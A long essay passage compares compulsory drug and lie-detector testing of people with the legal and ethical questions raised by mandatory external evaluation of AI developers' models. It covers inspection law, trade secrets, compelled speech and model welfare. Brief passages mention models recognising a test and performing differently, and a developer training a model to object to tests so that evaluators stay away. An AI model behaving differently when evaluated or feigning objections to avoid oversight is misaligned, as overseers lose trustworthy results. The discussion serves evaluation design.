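The law professor George Dery thought this result showed that the whole balancing method was absurd. His paper *Are Politicians More Deserving of Privacy Than Schoolchildren?* points out that candidates could take the test in their own doctor's office and see the result first, whereas Vernonia's pupils had to urinate with an adult listening. But even a mild intrusion needs some benefit to justify it, and Georgia's test would have caught almost nobody. *Chandler* is harder to reconcile with the customs case, where the government had no evidence of a drug problem either.

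The Court set another limit in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). A public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and gave positive results to the police. The Court refused to apply the exception, because the hospital's immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement.

### Lie detectors and private employers

The Constitution doesn't stop a private employer from testing staff on its own initiative, but Congress has restricted one kind of test. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even asking a worker or applicant to take a lie-detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses.

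The act has a few exceptions. An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if it reasonably suspects them and they had access to the missing property. It must explain the grounds in writing beforehand, and it can't fire the employee over the result or a refusal without further evidence. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some applicants. Even then, the person can stop the test at any time, and the examiner may not ask about religion, politics, race, sex or union membership.

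Government employers are exempt from the act altogether. The people most likely to face a routine polygraph test therefore get no protection from it.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council worked through an example of what this screening can achieve. In the example, an agency gives a polygraph test to all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means roughly that the test has a 90% chance of rating a random spy as more deceptive than a random loyal employee. The council thought real polygraph screening could not be this accurate.

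The agency must decide how suspicious a chart has to look before somebody fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to avoid false accusations | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies. The test wrongly fails only about 16% of loyal employees, but there are 999 loyal employees for every spy. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is therefore

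(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.5%.

The agency would accuse about 200 loyal employees for each spy it caught. If half the employees were spies, 4,000 spies and 800 loyal employees would fail the same test, and five out of six accusations would be right.

With the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that tested nobody and assumed all its employees were loyal would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

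Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The Customs Service likewise confirmed each positive urine test by a second laboratory method. The polygraph has no such follow-up test. The council therefore advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Spies may also learn to beat the test. IT World Canada mentions studies suggesting that silently counting backward can change the body's response to a question.

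The council accepted that polygraph screening might deter some spies and persuade other people to confess. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. If the agency's own managers believe it too, they may relax other precautions and trust a spy who has passed. The number of employees the Energy Department tested later fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

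### Foucault on the examination

Judges treat a compulsory test as a search that takes private information from someone. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault described the examination as a way of exercising power over people. His examples include school exams, military reviews and hospital rounds.

Foucault argues that an examination begins by making the subordinate visible. Kings had shown their power by displaying themselves, but an examiner can stay in the background while the soldier or pupil steps forward for inspection. The examiner writes down what he sees, and the institution builds up files that let it compare people with each other and with their own past, rank them by distance from a norm, and decide whom to promote, correct or exclude. Foucault calls a person documented and judged in this way a "case".

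School exams fit this account better than Vernonia's drug tests do. The drug tests literally made pupils visible and measured them against a norm, a clean sample. But they sorted pupils into two groups without ranking them, and the school kept the results for no more than a year.

Foucault also thought that people who might be under observation at any moment start policing themselves. The Supreme Court saw much the same effect as a benefit when it said that unpredictable tests would keep railroad workers sober. The philosopher Nancy Fraser objected in 1981 that Foucault gives no standard for telling acceptable from unacceptable power. His account can't show whether testing train drivers is wrong, but it helps explain why an accurate and painless test can still humiliate people.

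### Consent when refusal costs a job

The philosophers Joseph DesJardins and Ronald Duska argued in *Drug Testing in Employment* (1987) that employers are entitled only to information relevant to the job. In their view, the drug use of employees who do their work properly is none of the employer's business, and an employer can act on bad work without knowing its cause. They allowed an exception for jobs in which an impaired worker would be a clear and present danger to others. They didn't think consent could justify wider testing, because a worker who must choose between giving a sample and losing a job isn't choosing freely.

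Defenders of drug testing, such as Michael Cranford in a 1998 article, reply that poor performance can reveal a problem too late. A train driver's first visible mistake may kill people, so an employer with a duty to prevent such accidents has a reason to know about drug use even if the driver's work has been good so far.

This reply is convincing for train drivers, but it does little to justify testing an accountant. It also supports blood tests and checks of a driver's reactions better than urine tests, because they are better measures of whether the driver is impaired at work. Traces of a drug can stay in urine for weeks, so a driver who used marijuana on a day off might fail while sober. The Supreme Court answered in *Skinner* that the railroad rules relied mainly on blood tests, and that a urine result could still lead investigators to look further.

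The dispute about consent depends on the difference between a threat and an offer. Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that a threat makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been, while an offer doesn't. A railroad that hires only applicants who take a test is making a conditional offer. Telling a driver who joined 15 years before the rule existed to take the test or lose the job looks much more like a threat.

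Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that the comparison should be with what people have a right to. The driver's consent is then doubtful only if he had a right to keep his job without being tested, which is what the two sides disagree about. On this view, consent can't settle whether an employer may demand a test, because we must first know whether the demand is fair to know whether the driver agreed freely.

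American judges have mostly taken a similar approach. They accept that advance notice and the chance to stay away make a search less intrusive, but still ask whether it is reasonable. One judge defended airport searches partly because passengers could choose not to fly. A pupil can likewise avoid a drug test by giving up football, though that is a sacrifice. A soldier may have chosen to enlist but can't resign over a urine test. A prisoner hasn't consented at all, so testing him has to be justified by the danger of drugs in prison.

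## How testing a developer's system differs from testing a person

When the law compels an AI developer to submit a system for external evaluation, the evaluators test the company's product and take nothing from anyone's body. Most objections to drug tests and lie detectors therefore don't apply. But companies have legal rights of their own, and some evaluations intrude on people's privacy.

### Six points of comparison

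| | Testing a person | Testing a developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | A worker, soldier, pupil or prisoner | Usually a company |
| What the test measures | The same person's body, honesty or skill | A model, its safeguards or the company's records |
| Which way power runs | An institution tests someone who depends on it | A regulator or contractor tests a company that often knows more and pays better |
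| What the test intrudes on | Bodily privacy, dignity, private life | Trade secrets, money and launch dates; sometimes the privacy of customers or staff |
| What a bad result does | Can cost a job, a career or liberty | Leads to repairs, delay, a fine or withdrawal from sale |
| Whether testers can repeat it | A few times, on someone who remembers | Thousands of times, on identical copies |

A drug test measures the person who takes it, so a pupil who must take one can't send a substitute. A developer can hand over a model for testing and carry on with its other work. If the model does badly, the developer can retrain it or add a filter and ask for another test. A customs officer who loses a promotion over a false positive on a drug test, however, may have the result on file for years.

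Commanders and school principals test people who depend on them, whereas an AI evaluator is often weaker than the developer it examines. The EU's AI Office can fine the companies it examines, but those companies know far more about their models and can offer staff higher salaries. The office may also need a company's engineers to explain the tools it has demanded.

Repetition is a large practical advantage. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and its errors are independent. If testers run it five times and go with the majority, they are wrong only when at least three runs are wrong:

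10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Someone taking a lie-detector test for the fifth time knows the questions and may be exhausted, but testers can restore a model to the same state before every run. They can also change one word of a request to see whether that word causes the behavior. A flaw in the test would still affect every run, for example if the model recognized the test each time.

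A developer whose system is tested may lose secrets, time and money, which are easier to compensate than the humiliation a person may suffer when tested. But an evaluator who reads usage logs also reads what customers typed, sometimes about their health or marriages, and those customers had no say in the evaluation. METR's agreement with Anthropic puts customer data off limits, and a compulsory regime should do the same unless the evaluator can show why it needs the data to answer a particular question.

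### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises, though less strongly than homes. In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and asked for his license and his record of the vehicles and parts he had bought. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts on a police computer, found that some were stolen, and arrested him.

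In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection by six votes to three. Owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy, so officials may inspect without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and the inspections are necessary to serve that interest. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and what officials may inspect.

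The Court compared this reasoning to its "special needs" cases, but it gave businesses less protection than it later gave patients. Police officers could inspect the junkyard and arrest its owner for crimes they discovered, while the Charleston hospital's drug tests were unlawful largely because the results went to the police.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records on demand by five votes to four, because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries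 (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and that hotels posed no comparable risk to the public. Little concludes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that most government inspection programs now need to offer such a review.

AI developers could become a fifth such industry. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted its earlier warning that it would be absurd to always require a warrant to inspect a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, merely because its regulation was recent. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made a similar point about new industries in a dispute over a Kansas dog kennel. But American rules on frontier AI are few and very new, and California requires neither a license nor inspections, so a court today would probably find it easier to refuse to add AI developers to the list.

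A regulator could manage without the exception. It could send the developer a written demand, order it to preserve its logs and model versions, and give it a few days to challenge the demand before a judge. Surprise was essential at the junkyard because stolen parts pass through quickly. It matters much less when testing what a model can do. However, an official who suspects a developer of altering its records would have good reason to ask for a warrant and arrive unannounced.

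Continuous monitoring is a harder legal question. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry GPS trackers that run whenever the boat is in the water. According to the legal database Casemine, the First Circuit upheld this rule under *Burger* in November 2025. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that *Burger* allows inspections, "not warrantless surveillance". The EU's July regulation requires the European Commission to define the methods and duration of any real-time information sharing. An American law that required a permanent feed of a developer's monitoring records should set similar limits, whether or not the First Circuit was right.

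### Silence and company records

A person can refuse to give evidence that would help convict him of a crime, but an American company has no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury wanted records from a corporation whose only shareholder was Braswell. He argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that he must produce them, because he held them on behalf of the corporation. Prosecutors could use the records, but they couldn't tell a jury that Braswell had produced them.

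A developer can't use the risk of prosecution as a reason to withhold a log of its agents' break-ins, but it can still withhold its lawyers' confidential advice.

Companies have slightly more protection in the EU. In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission had questioned a French chemical company about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even incriminating ones, but that the Commission can't force it to admit the breach that the Commission has to prove. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the AI Office could ask which biological tests a developer ran before a launch, but it couldn't make the developer say whether it had knowingly released the model without adequate tests. This limit would hinder evaluators little, because they can judge the tests from the records and would learn nothing about the model from an admission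 drafted by lawyers.

### Trade secrets as property

Pesticide makers gave the US Environmental Protection Agency their safety data to get permission to sell their products. Monsanto sued when the law let the agency publish some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law promised when it submitted the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the new conditions and chose to accept them in return for permission to sell.

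In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which a grower must give something up. It distinguished *Monsanto*, which involved pesticides, as a case about dangerous products. For AI, a lot depends on whether selling a model is more like selling a dangerous product, such as pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins. A legislature would have a stronger legal position if it tied the information it demands to a specific danger and said in advance who would see it.

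xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has tried the property argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused in March 2026 to suspend the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The argument may be stronger for models released before the legislature passed the law, since their developers had no warning.

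Showing a secret to an evaluator who must keep it is a smaller intrusion than publishing it. The European Commission can ask a developer to mark its business secrets one by one, and may treat anything unmarked as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a developer's claim, the developer has a week to object before disclosure. If the developer objects, the Commission must issue a decision explaining its reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

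### Safety reports as compelled speech

American law treats an order to publish information as a regulation of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts use three standards for such orders:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default. The state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
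- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Most laws survive it.

Bernal chose the middle standard for AB 2013. He reasoned in his ruling that the summaries give people information about an actual or potential purchase (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges seemed skeptical of its case at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). In April, xAI had also sued Colorado over its AI law (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

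Safety reports are harder to defend than training-data summaries because developers must make predictions in them. On November 9, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one on California's climate disclosure laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the state may make companies report their own emissions, which are facts, but probably may not make them report how climate change threatens their business, because that requires subjective predictions.

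By the same reasoning, California could make a developer say whether outsiders had tested its model, but might not be able to make it publish an estimate of the risk that the model will help kill more than 50 people. California could reply that SB 53 only requires developers to summarize assessments made under their own frameworks. Sokhansanj and Arnold mention that an earlier Ninth Circuit panel had suggested a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing policies. But SB 53 also requires large developers to write a framework. The law's factual disclosures look fairly safe from legal challenge, and the risk assessments look less safe. The climate ruling could still change on appeal, and it doesn't bind courts in New York or Illinois.

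Direct testing avoids much of this difficulty, because an official who runs a test and publishes the result doesn't make the developer say anything. A developer might still claim that its model is itself protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argued, in defense of the earlier California bill SB 1047, that AI systems are better understood as tools for expression, which get weaker protection. If that is right, a legislature worried about free speech should prefer giving evaluators access over making developers assess their own systems. Compulsory access raises a Fourth Amendment issue instead, but *Patel* mainly requires that the developer have a chance to object.

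### What the two kinds of testing share

Candidates in Georgia could stop taking drugs before their chosen test date. A developer can likewise train a model on tasks that resemble the expected test, and the model may recognize the test without the developer's help. Unpredictable timing and unfamiliar questions help in both cases.

Both kinds of testing also rely on honest and competent examiners. To protect American transport workers from faulty drug tests, collectors divide each urine sample between two bottles, and a worker who fails can ask a different laboratory to test the second bottle. An AI regulator could similarly require developers and evaluators to preserve the exact model version, the tasks and the transcripts, so that a developer that disputed a result could have a second evaluator check it.

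Compulsory testing also tends to expand. School drug tests began with athletes in Vernonia and were later extended to choir members in Tecumseh. An AI regulator with access to safety records and customers' conversations would hold information that police, tax officials and immigration officers might want. A government could also use safety inspections to pressure a developer over its model's politics. The statute should therefore limit what evaluators may do with what they learn, with a narrow exception for immediate threats to life.

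### A developer who works alone

Few individual developers could afford to train a frontier model, but many can download a model and modify it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model just at the EU's threshold, that much computation would cost about $3.7 million at the rental price used earlier, so most hobbyists are exempt.

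A lone developer could lose his right to resist handing over his business's records by forming a corporation or a limited liability company. Braswell, whose business was a corporation, could have resisted if he had run it as a sole proprietor. The courts that heard his case before it reached the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an exception for corporations so small that they are merely their owner's alter ego. A limited liability company has no privilege against self-incrimination either, according to a court ruling quoted in a Justice Department (2019) brief.

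Rules written for companies can burden a person who works alone. Kansas required the owner of a dog kennel to make his premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. A company can leave someone at the front desk, but an owner who works alone has to stay near home. He claimed that the rule violated his right to travel. The Tenth Circuit rejected that claim but told the lower court to decide whether kennels are closely regulated and whether inspecting them without a warrant is reasonable.

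A model made by one person can be as dangerous as one made by a company, so evaluators should be able to test both. But when they test an individual developer's model, they should do it remotely or at an agreed time, get a warrant before entering the developer's home or searching their personal devices, and not make them answer questions that could incriminate them. These protections should apply whether or not the developer has incorporated.

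### Employees and embedded evaluators

An engineer who talks to evaluators about a model is a witness to the company's conduct. If the evaluators ask whether she uses drugs, owes money or might steal the model's weights, they are testing her, and the protections for people being tested should apply.

The Constitution restricts only the government, so it doesn't apply to METR's voluntary interviews at Anthropic. It could apply if a law compelled the interviews, as it applied to the railroads' tests in *Skinner*. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Court held that a state couldn't prosecute police officers using answers they had given under threat of losing their jobs.

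Legal limits on vetting people are weaker. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to background checks that asked about drug treatment and asked former landlords for any adverse information. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the checks, partly because federal law restricted who could see the answers.

Evaluators should tell employees whom they work for and who will see their notes, and let them bring their own lawyer. They should keep employees' names from managers where possible, although that is difficult when only three people knew about a decision. No one should lose a job for declining an interview or for speaking frankly in one. If staff with access to weights need security vetting, a body separate from the evaluators should do it, so that employees don't have to report problems to the same people who decide whether they pass.

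### A state laboratory tested by its own superiors

Suppose a defense ministry trains a model to find software flaws, and another office in the ministry tests it. The model is still a product, but the director of the office that trained it can't take the minister to court, and a fine would only move public money from one part of the government to another. The examiner also has reason to be lenient, because both offices answer to the same minister. The EU AI Act would not apply, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

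The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The government's nuclear weapons plants largely policed themselves for longer. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which sits outside the Department of Energy and sends safety recommendations to the energy secretary. The board can't order the department to do anything, but the secretary must respond publicly.

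A state AI laboratory needs the same kind of outside evaluator, with security clearance and a budget that the minister doesn't control. The evaluator should report to a legislative committee that is allowed to read the classified version. The safeguards that protect a company from the state, such as compensation for trade secrets, serve little purpose here. The laboratory's staff need more protection than a company's, because a soldier or an official who reports a bad result may be disobeying the person who tests him.

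### A model that might have interests

If a model had interests of its own, testing it could harm it, just as testing a person can harm that person. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, though they don't claim that any already is. They recommend that companies acknowledge the question, assess their models for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies.

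Long, Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that some safety practices would raise ethical problems if models were moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. Evaluators routinely deceive a model about its situation, read its internal states and alter it, all of which would be questionable if done to a person without consent. They can also copy a model and run a distressing scenario 10,000 times, which is an easy way to gather evidence if the model feels nothing but might otherwise cause 10,000 episodes of distress.

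Testers would struggle to find out whether a test harms a model. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that language models learn from a lot of human writing about feelings, so they can produce convincing signs of sentience without being sentient. A model's objection to a test is therefore weak evidence that the test harms it, and a developer could train a model to object in order to keep evaluators away.

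The published arguments support easy precautions more than an exemption from testing. In 2025, Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights of models it had released publicly. Evaluators could keep the versions they test, avoid repeating apparently distressing scenarios once they have enough data, and record signs of distress for researchers to study. An outsider should decide whether any such sign justifies changing a test, because the developer would benefit from having a reason to stop the test.
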